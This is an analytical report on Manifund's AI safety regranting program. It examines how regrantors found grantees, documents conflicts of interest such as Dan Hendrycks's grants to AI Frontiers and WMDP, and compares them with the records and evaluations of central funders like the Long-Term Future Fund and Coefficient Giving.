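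The hardest case to classify is a $100,000 feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. Petr Salaba's *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment* names Epistea, a charity, as the film's fiscal host. Epistea appears on the 2023 list with $229,000 from Lightspeed Grants, another program that Jaan Tallinn financed, but a grant to the host three years ago is weak evidence that other funders had heard of the filmmaker. Leech, who gave $97,000, used to produce the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Chen cited Salaba's work with its host, Dwarkesh Patel, as a credential. This grant may therefore have come from a regrantor's unusual contacts, since few AI safety grantmakers know many filmmakers.

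### New people and familiar names

Peters comes closest to the kind of grantee that supporters of regranting promise to reach. He is a software engineer near Sydney who received the $32,000 career-transition grant that Joel Becker made in September 2025. According to Manifund's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research & Software Engineering*, he had no other funding. Becker asked him to apply because he believed Peters was spending only about a day and a half a week on AI safety and couldn't afford to spend more. Becker made the grant mainly because his colleagues at METR were more excited about Peters than about any other outsider building on their work.

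Becker later gave another $41,000 for research on AI systems' hacking abilities, and then $150,000 to Lyptus Research, which Peters had founded by then. Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* lists Becker's first two regrants as the only money the group had received. Becker complained that Peters kept asking for too little. He would have considered giving more than $150,000, but his budget had run out, so he began contacting other funders on the group's behalf.

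The network that mattered here was professional, since METR's staff knew Peters through his research. They could have told a foundation the same things they told Becker, but the foundation would not have had someone who heard the praise at work and had the money to act on it that week.

The largest project of the cycle also applied because a regrantor asked it to, but other funders already knew of it. Forethought studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, and its leaders include the philosopher William MacAskill. Forethought reported in *Research on how to navigate the transition* that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months and that both Coefficient Giving and Longview had recommended it to donors. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for expansion, with its basic budget already covered until mid-December 2026. Five regrantors contributed $365,000.

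Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 of that. He had talked to grantmakers and concluded that large donors probably wouldn't close the gap. Open Philanthropy approved of Forethought but couldn't give it money directly, for reasons Nanda didn't consider important. He admitted that he hadn't engaged much with its research and was relying on people he respected. He said he had found nothing better to do with his budget, though he stood by the grant on its merits. Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who gave $100,000, knew the work much better and wrote that it had opened up several new areas for his safety research.

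Forethought also doesn't fit Manifund's own advice for 2025. Manifund said that Open Philanthropy should already know about any organization that has raised over $1 million, and it preferred grants to people with less money and visibility. For example, it was less excited by Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS than by his grants to the students he had mentored there.

Regrantors can help when a large funder knows about a project but can't or won't pay for it. One example is work on acausal cooperation, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate because each expects the other to reason in a similar way. One of the three researchers helps run a lab at Carnegie Mellon University, so the team was hardly unknown. But Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, doesn't fund this kind of research, as Larsen noted on the grant's page, Manifund's *Acausal safety*.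 Larsen also warned that the team might make no progress, and that progress might be harmful. Three regrantors gave $80,000 anyway. Whether that was wise depends on whether Good Ventures has a good reason not to fund this research, which the grant records don't show.

With AI Digest, the regrantor disagreed with the foundation. AI Digest makes interactive demonstrations of what AI can do, and Open Philanthropy's *Sage AI Explainers* records a $550,000 grant for it. Becker gave it $72,000 in the 2025 cycle. He was most interested in its AI Village, where AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public. In the comments on AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, he wrote that other funders saw the project as public communication, whereas he thought it could be important science. Chen worried that Manifund had no advantage here because other funders could easily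 consider the project. Becker replied that the other funders were being far too unambitious. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on his judgment of the project, and he didn't need to know anyone Open Philanthropy didn't.

Several of these grants also used up leftover money. Becker put the rest of his budget at the time into AI Digest, and Larsen put the rest of his into acausal research. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone about half of what he had left, though he noted that he had meant to fund individuals who study scheming. These grants, along with Nanda's remark that he had found nothing better, suggest that some very well-connected regrantors ran short of promising newcomers before they ran short of money. Most regrants had been new to the Future Fund in 2022, but by 2025 other funders had spent three more years getting to know the field.

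Other funders supported some of the same people and organizations in 2023 too. Besides Timaeus and Apollo, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that autumn includes $52,000 for a study of "trajectory models", apparently by Joseph Bloom, whom Manifund counts among its best finds, and $325,800 for SaferAI, more than a year before Adam Gleave's regrant. Ten of the roughly 90 Lightspeed grants on the list were for less than $10,000, so regrantors weren't the only funders making small grants. But both programs differed from a typical committee. The fund's method deliberately favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, which makes it the central funder most likely to agree with a regrantor.

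### How Becker found his first eight grantees

A ledger rarely shows how a regrantor found a project. Becker has explained how he found the projects for the eight grants in his first round. He dates those grants to 2022, but the program began in 2023, and the transactions on his Manifund profile, *Joel Becker*, are also from 2023.

Becker started with $50,000 and thought his advantage would be an unusually large professional network. He had run a selective fellowship and expected to repeat that success by asking people he knew whom to fund. Afterwards he thought he had been largely wrong. Only one grant, $10,000 to Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, came from asking his network for recommendations, and the person who recommended Sadler had already regranted to Sadler. Only one other grant, to Robert Long, came from private knowledge that Becker would have had without being a regrantor.

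Yet Long and two others asked for money only because of Becker, so a funder relying on an application form would not have received their requests, however good its judgment. The other two were Zhonghao He, who wanted to map connections between neuroscience and interpretability, and Alexa Pan, who wrote about China's cybersecurity emergency center. The three grants came to $10,450, about a fifth of what Becker gave in that round.

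Most of the other recipients were known but awkward to fund. Becker thought that Open Philanthropy had more or less declined to fund two of them, and that ChinaTalk and Holly Elmore's moratorium campaign were difficult for philanthropists to support. But Lightspeed recommended $88,900 for Elmore's campaign in the same half-year, compared with Becker's $2,500. By his own count, Becker was the first donor to nearly all his projects, and most of them later received significant money from others. This is better evidence that regrantors fund people early than that they reach people nobody else would.

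Becker had several explanations for why his network produced so little. He had been socially isolated that year, and he suspected that opportunities come up in conversation and that a list of contacts can't replace it. People didn't bring him ideas for new organizations because part of a $50,000 budget couldn't pay for one. And the people he asked weren't in the habit of looking for things to fund. He still thought his network might be an advantage later, and Peters's case is some evidence that he was right. By 2025 Becker had a bigger budget and colleagues at METR who followed the kind of work Peters did.

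Becker's eight grants count against the simple version of the claim that regrantors' advantage comes from their networks, in which a funder finds well-connected people, gives them money and waits for good projects to appear. They can't refute the broader claim, because they are only eight grants by one person, who was also judging himself. Becker's most distinctive contribution was telling people that they should ask for money. Manifund now looks for "taste, dealflow, and hustle" in a regrantor, and Becker's first round depended heavily on hustle, which a foundation could also hire for.

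### Who the regrantors know

If regrantors mostly fund people in their own circles, it matters a lot who they are. When Manifund introduced its first cohort on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, a commenter complained that it seemed to include nobody from Africa, Latin America or much of Asia. The commenter also wanted more women and more people from the humanities and social sciences. In the commenter's view, regrantors who all knew the same people would lose the main advantage of regranting, which is exploration.

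Manifund's team agreed that the cohort was extremely concentrated in the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area. They put this down to living there themselves, regretted having so few regrantors from Britain, and asked for introductions to people elsewhere. Another commenter thought any new project has to recruit from its founders' contacts at first. A regrantor who lived in Latin America said living there had basically no effect on their grants. They thought Manifund should look for people who know of different opportunities and have different ideas about how to reduce the risks, and they thought it had done a decent job.

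The 2025 ledger fits that reply fairly well. The regrantors that year included people from Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, which both started in London, but also from Anthropic, METR and MATS, so they came mainly from organizations well known in AI safety. Some of the money went further afield. Kidd gave $5,000 toward travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference and $12,000 to a governance group focused on China, and Chen gave $5,000 to Safe AI Germany. Peters, in Australia, received about ten times as much as those three grants combined, and was found through a connection to METR, in Berkeley. Regrantors' colleagues may affect whom they can find more than where they live does.

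Manifund's wish list of regrantors for 2026 has 34 names. Fifteen had already been Manifund regrantors, and another four led or worked on projects that it had funded early. Manifund lists six as employees of AI companies and only one under "People with interesting networks", a category in which it admits it could use more people. That person is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety center in Berkeley where Rachel Weinberg, also on the list, is a senior program manager. The student may well know young people whom nobody else on the list knows, but including the student extends the list's reach only slightly beyond the Bay Area.

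Manifund has a good reason to invite former regrantors back, since their past grants are its best evidence about their judgment. But this is in tension with the argument in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* that any one grantmaker can see only so much. Adding a sixteenth former regrantor does less to address that limit than adding someone from Nairobi or Seoul, whose judgment nobody in Berkeley has had a chance to test.

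Manifund is also trying to fill the gap by seeking self-funded regrantors, and says it especially wants those whose networks are "currently undercovered". It says it is also considering paying scouts for referrals, or building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to pick out people who should apply. In June 2026, Kidd gave $4,000 to a similar project, a searchable directory of everyone in the field. If such tools work, any funder could use them, and private networks would matter less. But the tools would still miss soft information and people who haven't entered the field yet.

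### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger lists only the grants that regrantors made, not the proposals they rejected or the people they met and decided not to encourage. So it can't show whether Peters was the best of fifty unknown engineers or the only one Becker heard about. It also can't show how many people without connections posted a request on the site and got no answer, which was the real concern behind the complaint about the Bay Area.

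Becker has said that he passed on a few projects that excited him because he thought other grantmakers could evaluate them with less effort. All of them got money from people he considered more expert. Central funders found these projects without his help, so recording such decisions would make regrantors look less necessary, though it would also make their judgment look better.

The grant records also don't show what grantees would have done without the money, and a fast regrant can prevent the best evidence of this from emerging. When Becker funded Peters in 2025, Peters had applications under way with Open Philanthropy's career-transition program and a British alignment fund. His proposal promised that he would coordinate with the other funders, or withdraw, if one grant met his needs. If Becker had waited a few months, it would have become clear whether a central funder would choose Peters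 too, but Peters might have spent those months working a day and a half a week.

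## Conflicts of interest and thin vetting: the documented cases

Joel Becker heard about Sean Peters from colleagues at METR, and a donor who distrusted regrantors might call that favoritism. Critics use the word for three different things: funding a project the regrantor helps to run, funding a friend or colleague, and funding someone whose ability the regrantor knows from their work. Helping to run a project or being friends with the grantee creates a conflict of interest, a tie that could sway the decision. Knowing someone's work mainly gives the regrantor better information, which is what donors hope to get from regranting. Real grants can be hard to sort this way because people who respect each other's work often end up on the same projects and sometimes live together.

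### Two grants by Dan Hendrycks

The clearest example of a regrantor funding his own project is the $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks gave to AI Frontiers, an AI safety publication. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that created it, and he became its editor-in-chief. The proposal, Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, lists him first among three team members, all from CAIS. The requested money was for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing. Under "Conflicts of interest", Hendrycks wrote only that he would be advising the project. That understated his role, although the team list on the same page showed it. He explained the grant amount by writing that he had reviewed a budget, which is a weak check when the budget comes from one's own organization.

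Richardson thought the grant was a reasonable use of money and liked the first articles, but questioned whether it was a good use of a regranting program. A donor who trusts Hendrycks because of his work at CAIS could give to CAIS directly. A donor might instead trust him to find and judge other people's work, but this grant made no use of that ability. Richardson wanted to treat such grants with extra skepticism, not forbid them.

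Hendrycks disputed the criticism, replying that AI Frontiers had been out for only a couple of weeks. He said his earlier grant to WMDP would be a better example because it had similar characteristics and more time to show results.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether an AI model has knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers use it to measure "unlearning", the removal of such knowledge from a trained model. Hendrycks gave the project $190,000 in January 2024, and he was right that the two grants are similar. The proposal, Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, describes both research leads in the third person, while its author promises to help advise them and mentions having a long record in AI safety research. So Hendrycks apparently wrote at least part of the request as well as the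 recommendation to fund it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which presented the results, lists Hendrycks as one of two senior authors credited with "equal advising". At least 15 authors, including Hendrycks and one of the two lead authors, gave CAIS as an affiliation.

| | AI Frontiers | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Regrant | $250,000 | $190,000, after a request for $280,000 |
| Hendrycks's role | Team member, then editor-in-chief | Adviser and senior author |
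| What he disclosed | That he would be advising the project | That he would be helping to advise the project |
| What the money was for | Staff salaries and marketing | Outside consultants and contractors |
| Manifund's later view | A weaker fit for regranting (2025) | One of six top successes (2026) |

The one real difference between the grants is that the WMDP money was meant for outside experts who would write the questions, whereas the AI Frontiers money was largely for staff on a CAIS project. Otherwise, Manifund's two verdicts differ mainly because it judged the grants at different times and for different reasons. Richardson considered whether a regrant was the right way to pay for AI Frontiers two weeks after its launch. Manifund assessed what WMDP had achieved in 2026, when WMDP was already the standard test in its area of research.

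The 2026 appeal also leaves out the tie. It describes WMDP as a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate and names Hendrycks only as the regrantor, so a donor would naturally conclude that he had spotted two promising students. He may well have, but he also advised them, and some of the project's success is presumably due to his advice and his colleagues' work. The grant is therefore poor evidence of how well he would choose among projects he had no part in. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, and its proposal listed no other funding, so the regrant may still have made a large difference.

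A regrantor without a stake might have weighed CAIS differently. Ryan Kidd, commenting on a proposal connected with CAIS, wrote that he thought the organization was great but would first look for projects that the large funders were less likely to fund.

### Housemates, advisers and admired researchers

Becker's $7,200 grant to Robert Long, which came about because they had been housemates, is the best-documented regrant to a friend. Becker disclosed the tie on Manifund's form, which asks about romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family relationships. He also admitted on the grant's page that he was far out of his depth on AI consciousness and was relying on Long not to make bad decisions. Nobody objected there, and the one other donor who commented was enthusiastic and offered to help pay for an extension.

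A strict rule against funding housemates would have prevented the grant, but Becker wouldn't have made it if he had never lived with Long. A second opinion from a specialist in consciousness would have added expertise Becker lacked while still making use of what he knew, though a $7,200 grant might not have been worth the specialist's time. Manifund's 2026 appeal also lists this grant among its successes but doesn't mention that the two had been housemates.

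Kidd's disclosures are unusually thorough. In 2024 he paid the full $5,000 that AI Safety ANZ, a group in Australia and New Zealand, needed to rent an office in Sydney for two months. He also paid the full cost of a weekend training course run by the same organizer. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to the group and an unpaid speaker at its careers conference, and that other Australian conferences had covered his travel. He defended the course grant by saying he probably knew the Australian talent pool better than other funders did. He had gained that knowledge through years of attending the events that also created his conflict of interest.

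Kidd was more cautious about a study of how much good AI safety organizations do. He helps run MATS, sits on the board of another organization and advises several more, so the study might have evaluated his own work. He paid for only part of it, partly to reduce the conflict, and asked the researcher to publish the key results so that others could spot errors. He also pointed out that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of the projects he funded. Every regrantor who hopes for another budget has this conflict, which Manifund's question about ties to the recipient doesn't cover. It gives them a reason to describe their grantees' results favorably.

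Evan Hubinger funded a founder whose work he knew from mentoring them. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave more money, more quickly, to Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic. In 2023 Perez was supervising four projects by outside collaborators and running short of money for computing. He contacted Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 within days. Aschenbrenner called the projects worthwhile but relied heavily on Perez's reputation and enthusiasm for them. By late October two projects had led to conference submissions, and Aschenbrenner gave his remaining $200,000.

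Those results came quickly, and a careful review in the summer might only have delayed them. But $400,000 is more than 50 times what Becker gave Long, and the published reasons for the first grant fill only a few short paragraphs. Aschenbrenner's comments on Manifund's *4 different projects* don't mention conflicts of interest, so outsiders can't tell whether he had any.

More recent grants show how closely regrantors' organizations are connected. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone and disclosed that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone on new projects. Her colleague Thomas Larsen noted a conflict of interest on his own $10,000 grant to Lightcone. Three other regrantors had each given $5,000 to the AI Futures Project in May 2025, according to Manifund's ledger. Each of these grants may be good, but together they mean that a regrantor judging a project may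 also be judging the employer of someone who could later fund that regrantor.

### Budgets for Manifund's own staff

When Manifund launched in 2023, the argument was over who received budgets. Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who had helped build the platform, were married to each other, and each had $50,000 to give away. A commenter on the launch announcement asked whether Manifund was choosing regrantors from people its team knew and liked.

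Chen answered that the budgets were mainly meant to test the site by using it. Weinberg said making real grants had already led her to change the questions regrantors answer and how the site displays projects that need more money. Chen also noted that staff at other effective altruism funders make grants, and said Manifund had told its main donor about the plan in advance. That donor had nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund's team had picked those with $50,000 budgets, including themselves.

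Several commenters accepted that staff should test their own product but thought $10,000 would be enough. One asked why most of it couldn't be play money, since Chen's other company ran a prediction market with it. Chen replied that $10,000 pays for a month or two of someone's salary, or about one regrant. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund added that applicants will answer questions from someone with real money to give, but would be doing the tester a favor by answering them for a simulation. Another commenter was not fully satisfied but thought that only the donor had standing to object.

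Weinberg agreed that it looked bad, but argued that the money would otherwise have stayed in a bank account, not gone to a better-qualified regrantor. That may have been true that summer, but by January 2024 the money set aside for regrantors had run out, so she had to cut the WMDP grant by $90,000 when she approved it. If the staff budgets came from the same fund, their combined $100,000 would have covered the shortfall.

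The two budgets also contributed to grants that Manifund now counts among its best. Weinberg's helped start Timaeus, and Chen was one of the two regrantors behind the grants to Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom. These grants are some evidence of good judgment, but they don't answer the critics, who were asking how Manifund had chosen its regrantors. Staff had a good reason to make some grants, since they were testing the website, but that is a poor way to decide who should be a regrantor. An outside board or the donor could have set the staff budgets, so that staff could still test the website without choosing themselves.

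### What gets checked before the money goes out

Manifund's staff review a grant's legality and charitable purpose but don't normally reassess the project's quality, since regranting is largely meant to avoid that. Regrantors report their own conflicts of interest. Manifund says it applies a stricter standard to projects that a regrantor advises, but in the public comment approving WMDP, Weinberg mentioned only that the research was within Manifund's scope and that there was too little money left. Staff may have discussed Hendrycks's role privately.

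The Future Fund's staff also screened regrants, including for conflicts of interest. Beckstead and colleagues reported that the screening stopped a few grants that looked harmful or inappropriate, and may have stopped good ones when staff were unsure about the risks. They didn't say how many grants they refused because of a conflict.

The depth of vetting depends mostly on the regrantor. Becker consulted two people he trusted before funding ChinaTalk. When Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, he wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and hadn't examined how PIBBSS selected its applicants. He knew and respected one of its directors, and he hoped that PIBBSS had the expertise he lacked. Critics worry about this kind of thin vetting, and they know about this case only because Kidd described it.

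Public write-ups make up for some of this. Regrantors have to state their reasons and doubts, and readers can compare a disclosure with the rest of the page, as with AI Frontiers. But most readers see the write-up after the regrantor has decided, and it contains only what the regrantor chose to include. Manifund's page for Aschenbrenner's later $200,000 grant to Epoch AI reports no conflicts of interest and a confidential budget, so readers have to trust the regrantor on both. Publicity also affects who applies. At its launch, Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to ask other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which could keep a grant private.

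### Naming the regrantors

The Future Fund's decision to keep most regrantors' names secret led to an argument in 2022. Supporters of secrecy feared that naming regrantors would bring flattery, tailored pitches and a flood of requests. Critics objected that secrecy hides nepotism, because outsiders who don't know who recommended a grant can't notice that it went to the regrantor's housemate.

Manifund's experience gives some support to both sides. Kidd's public profile lists the kinds of projects he wants to fund, including shared offices for AI safety outside San Francisco and London, and an applicant could easily write a proposal to match. Some of that tailoring is useful, because applicants can learn from the list which projects have a chance. Public names also help applicants who have no connections. Someone in Nairobi can write to Kidd through his profile, whereas a secret regrantor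 mostly hears from people who already know them or whom they seek out. Secrecy may therefore encourage favoritism as well as hide it.

The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private, but its staff knew them and checked for conflicts. The public had to trust those staff, and the records that might have vindicated them were never released. A program could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and disclosure by keeping names private while regrantors are spending their budgets and publishing them afterwards. Applicants would then have less chance to flatter regrantors, but they also couldn't look up whom to ask.

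### Central funders and the same social world

Central funders have conflicts too, and the best-documented one involved the Long-Term Future Fund and its largest source of money, Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later while remaining chair. Max Daniel, who chaired a sister fund for effective altruism projects, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was providing a substantial part of both funds' budgets and had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs for a year.

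The harm from these conflicts of interest is that an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could find one of its employees in charge of the next fund they tried, and that fund had reason not to annoy its main donor. None of this means that anyone steered money to a friend. In 2023 EA Funds announced changes meant to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Both chairs would step down, and EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again. Parikh would report to a different board member. Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund, so the funds would have to persuade other donors first. A commenter pointed out that the new rule covered only chairs, so other fund managers could still hold both jobs.

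In the same discussion, a longtime donor said the two funds looked like a pot of money for friends of the people in charge, but later conceded that this might be outdated or unfair to the Long-Term Future Fund. The donor, who worked on how diseases spread through the air, thought the movement's funders trusted people who shared their values more than the leading experts. When someone from the fund asked for examples, the donor offered to talk privately but didn't want to dispute individual grants in public. That reluctance is understandable in a small field, but it left other readers unable to judge the complaint.

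A similar dispute concerned Open Philanthropy's own grants for technical AI safety in 2021 and 2022. A critic listed groups that had received substantial funding, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and argued that close ties to the foundation's staff seemed almost necessary to get money. Another participant objected that the list was only a subset of the large grants. A third explained the ties differently, saying that people in AI safety move to Berkeley to be near others in the field, so grantmakers and researchers end up sharing offices, parties and friends. If the foundation refused every grant with a possible conflict, its staff would have to avoid dating almost anyone they knew, because nearly everyone in their circle depended on its money.

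The critic proposed regranting as a remedy. The third participant doubted it would help much, suspecting that the new regrantors would be the people already receiving grants. Manifund's later choices partly support this suspicion. Perez, whose projects received $400,000 in regrants in 2023, was a regrantor by 2025. So was Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, which had received $335,000. People also move between the two systems. Larsen was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund two years before he made the Manifund grants described above (Bergal 2023, *April 2023*). He presumably had much the same friends and colleagues in both roles.

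The rules around him did differ. At the fund, a colleague could score an application lower, and at Coefficient Giving, at least one other person has to approve a typical grant. A regrantor with a conflict needs no such agreement, so a bad decision is harder to stop. The protection a second person provides depends on whether they have the same friends and how closely they examine the grant. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the second person was usually just the chair.

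Most of the documented conflicts of interest in individual grants come from Manifund, but Manifund also asks its regrantors about conflicts in public and leaves the answers online. A committee member's friendship with an applicant may never appear in a grant database, even if the member disclosed it to colleagues and took no part in the decision. The critic of Open Philanthropy suggested publishing, for each field, the share of money going to organizations whose leaders had been in intimate relationships with its grantmakers. Nobody has published that figure for a central funder or a regranting program, or measured how common friendships and shared projects are in either. The documented cases therefore can't show whether regrantors or central grantmakers favor their friends more.

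## How well central funders' AI safety grants have turned out

Comparing regrantors with central funders requires knowing how the central funders' grants turned out, and few people have checked. The most systematic public attempt seems to be a review of 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants, and it is more than five years old.

### Two rounds of grants, looked up online

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after they were made. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and compared the results of the other 23 with what one might have expected.

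| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 percent of the money. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which he found intuitively disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks in search of hits. The rate could be anywhere from 48 percent, if all six grants in the last row failed, to 74 percent, if they all succeeded. Those six averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

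Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and contacted very few people. At first he was inclined to treat a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published only two of his assessments. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he pointed out that the value of the videos depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure. The other assessment was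 of a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. He rated it "as successful as expected", relying largely on the organizer's account.

This evidence is limited, but Sempere chose his sample more fairly than Manifund chose its six successes. The two records still can't be compared, because Sempere counted a modest project that went to plan as a success.

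He found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to do significantly better than the others. This is a reason for regrantors to be cautious about betting on newcomers. But regrantors may also be useful here, because a colleague can know about unpaid work that never appeared online, as Joel Becker's colleagues did with Sean Peters.

Sempere shared the other assessments only with some of the fund's managers, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Later grants are harder for outsiders to follow. As chair, Asya Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that 11 percent of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that the fund didn't publish.

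One later failure did become public. In July 2022 the fund gave $100,000 to a small company for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Nearly two years later there was no sign of the game. The manager who evaluated the application agreed the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said most early-stage projects like this produce nothing. He or she added that good opportunities had been unusually scarce at the time relative to the available money. Another manager doubted that educational games work at all.

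The fund had paid without tying the money to milestones. It later considered using milestones for similar projects, but agreeing on them could easily double the time an evaluation takes. A committee made this grant, though critics expect grants like it from a regrantor acting alone.

### What Giving What We Can could verify

Giving What We Can, an organization that advises donors, examined the fund in 2023 and recommended it. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the organization concluded that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to record its reasoning better and reply to applicants faster. These findings are mostly about how the fund worked and include little about what its grantees achieved. The researchers had about ten working days for each organization they evaluated, and spent much of that time on planning and discussion.

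Townsend's (2023) companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, shows how little such an evaluation can check. The fund makes fewer and larger grants than the Long-Term Future Fund did and spends more time on each. Townsend was impressed by Longview's reasoning, but he could read nearly the full case for only some of the grants, and he saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded. One grant was in a technical area he had no experience in, so he could conclude only that the reasoning for it looked logical and complete enough.

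Townsend checked the results of one older Longview grant, and the grantee had performed at least as well as Longview had forecast. Longview revisited its forecasts only when considering a renewal.

He thought the Long-Term Future Fund had more to improve in its processes than Longview did, but found no clear reason for a donor to prefer either. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded, while Longview's fund was more likely to replace money from other donors. So the Long-Term Future Fund may have had as much counterfactual impact per dollar, even though it investigated less. Supporters of regranting could make the same argument about regrantors.

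Townsend disclosed that his organization, Giving What We Can, had conflicts of interest. It had started Longview's fund and written the fund's public reports, and it was part of Effective Ventures, the charity that also housed the Long-Term Future Fund. The evaluation didn't cover regranting, and Townsend described Manifund as a platform rather than an expert evaluator.

*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both funds among the next priorities to re-evaluate, but both then announced that they were closing. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators and grantmakers that year, and only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027.

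Until then, Giving What We Can has no recommended AI safety fund with a current evaluation. On its page about the *Transformative AI Fund*, it says it still thinks pooled funds with specialized grantmakers are generally the best way for donors to support this work. That may be right, but it hasn't compared such funds with regranting in its evaluations.

### What Coefficient Giving publishes

Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, so its record matters most. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger listed its biggest wins, writing that its global health grants had saved more than 100,000 lives and its farm animal grants had improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals. He gave no such number for AI, but wrote that Coefficient had jumpstarted the field seven years before ChatGPT and had supported people who went on to do field-defining work. This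 vaguer claim is understandable because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented, but it is much harder to check.

Berger's main AI example is the training program MATS. Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Since MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, many alumni might have entered the field without it. Berger disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December.

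This looks like the sort of early, unpromising-looking bet that regrantors say large funders miss. Other funders can claim some of the credit too, since Bergal named MATS among the Long-Term Future Fund's great grants, along with Robert Miles and Manifold Markets. Evan Hubinger knew to fund Timaeus because he had mentored one of its founders at MATS, so one of the regrantors' best-known successes came out of a program that central funders had paid for.

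Much of what Coefficient Giving publishes is about spending. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024, which Berger considered a slow start, to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Its September 2026 update called the dollar figures a proxy for finding many opportunities that excite its staff, so they reflect what staff expected when they made the grants. Renewals are better evidence of results, because staff have by then seen some of the work. The same update reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab known for its work on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. But in renewing grants the funder is judging its own earlier choices, and the update gives no success rate for them.

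Coefficient follows its grants but keeps much of what it learns private. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post by the head of one of its AI teams, says staff learn from watching what impact grants did or didn't have and from private information that grantees share only with funders. When a commenter asked why several well-regarded groups still needed money, the team leader declined to discuss specific groups, but wrote that for some grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, "I know of specific information that makes me bearish". Grantees may speak more frankly to a funder that keeps what they say confidential, but other funders then make decisions without that information, and donors can't tell how often Coefficient's judgment was right.

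Another commenter thought Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong. A former head of an AI policy group complained that funders had never explained how many bills a group with $2 million should be able to influence, or how many officials it should meet, so the group couldn't tell what would count as success. Without such targets, funders can't easily tell either. On the public evidence, central funders' AI safety grants are as unproven as regrantors'.

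### Committees with too many applications

Donors have little evidence about results, but they might still trust central funders because those funders evaluate applications more carefully. How carefully they evaluate each one depends on how many they have to review.

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, while its managers still worked only a few hours a week. The share it funded nearly doubled, from 16 to 30 percent. That doesn't show that standards fell, since the fund had much more money to give and may have had better applicants. Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the grants had got worse. She thought the fund had become less reliable, however, and described it as having turned from a lively forum into a "solitary grantmaking machine", with discussion among managers largely gone.

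Part of the workload came from the fund's decision, at Ozzie Gooen's suggestion, to stop holding three rounds a year and let people apply at any time. Managers then had to keep track of hundreds of separate deadlines. The change also brought in projects that other funders never saw, and Bergal still thought it had made the fund much more useful.

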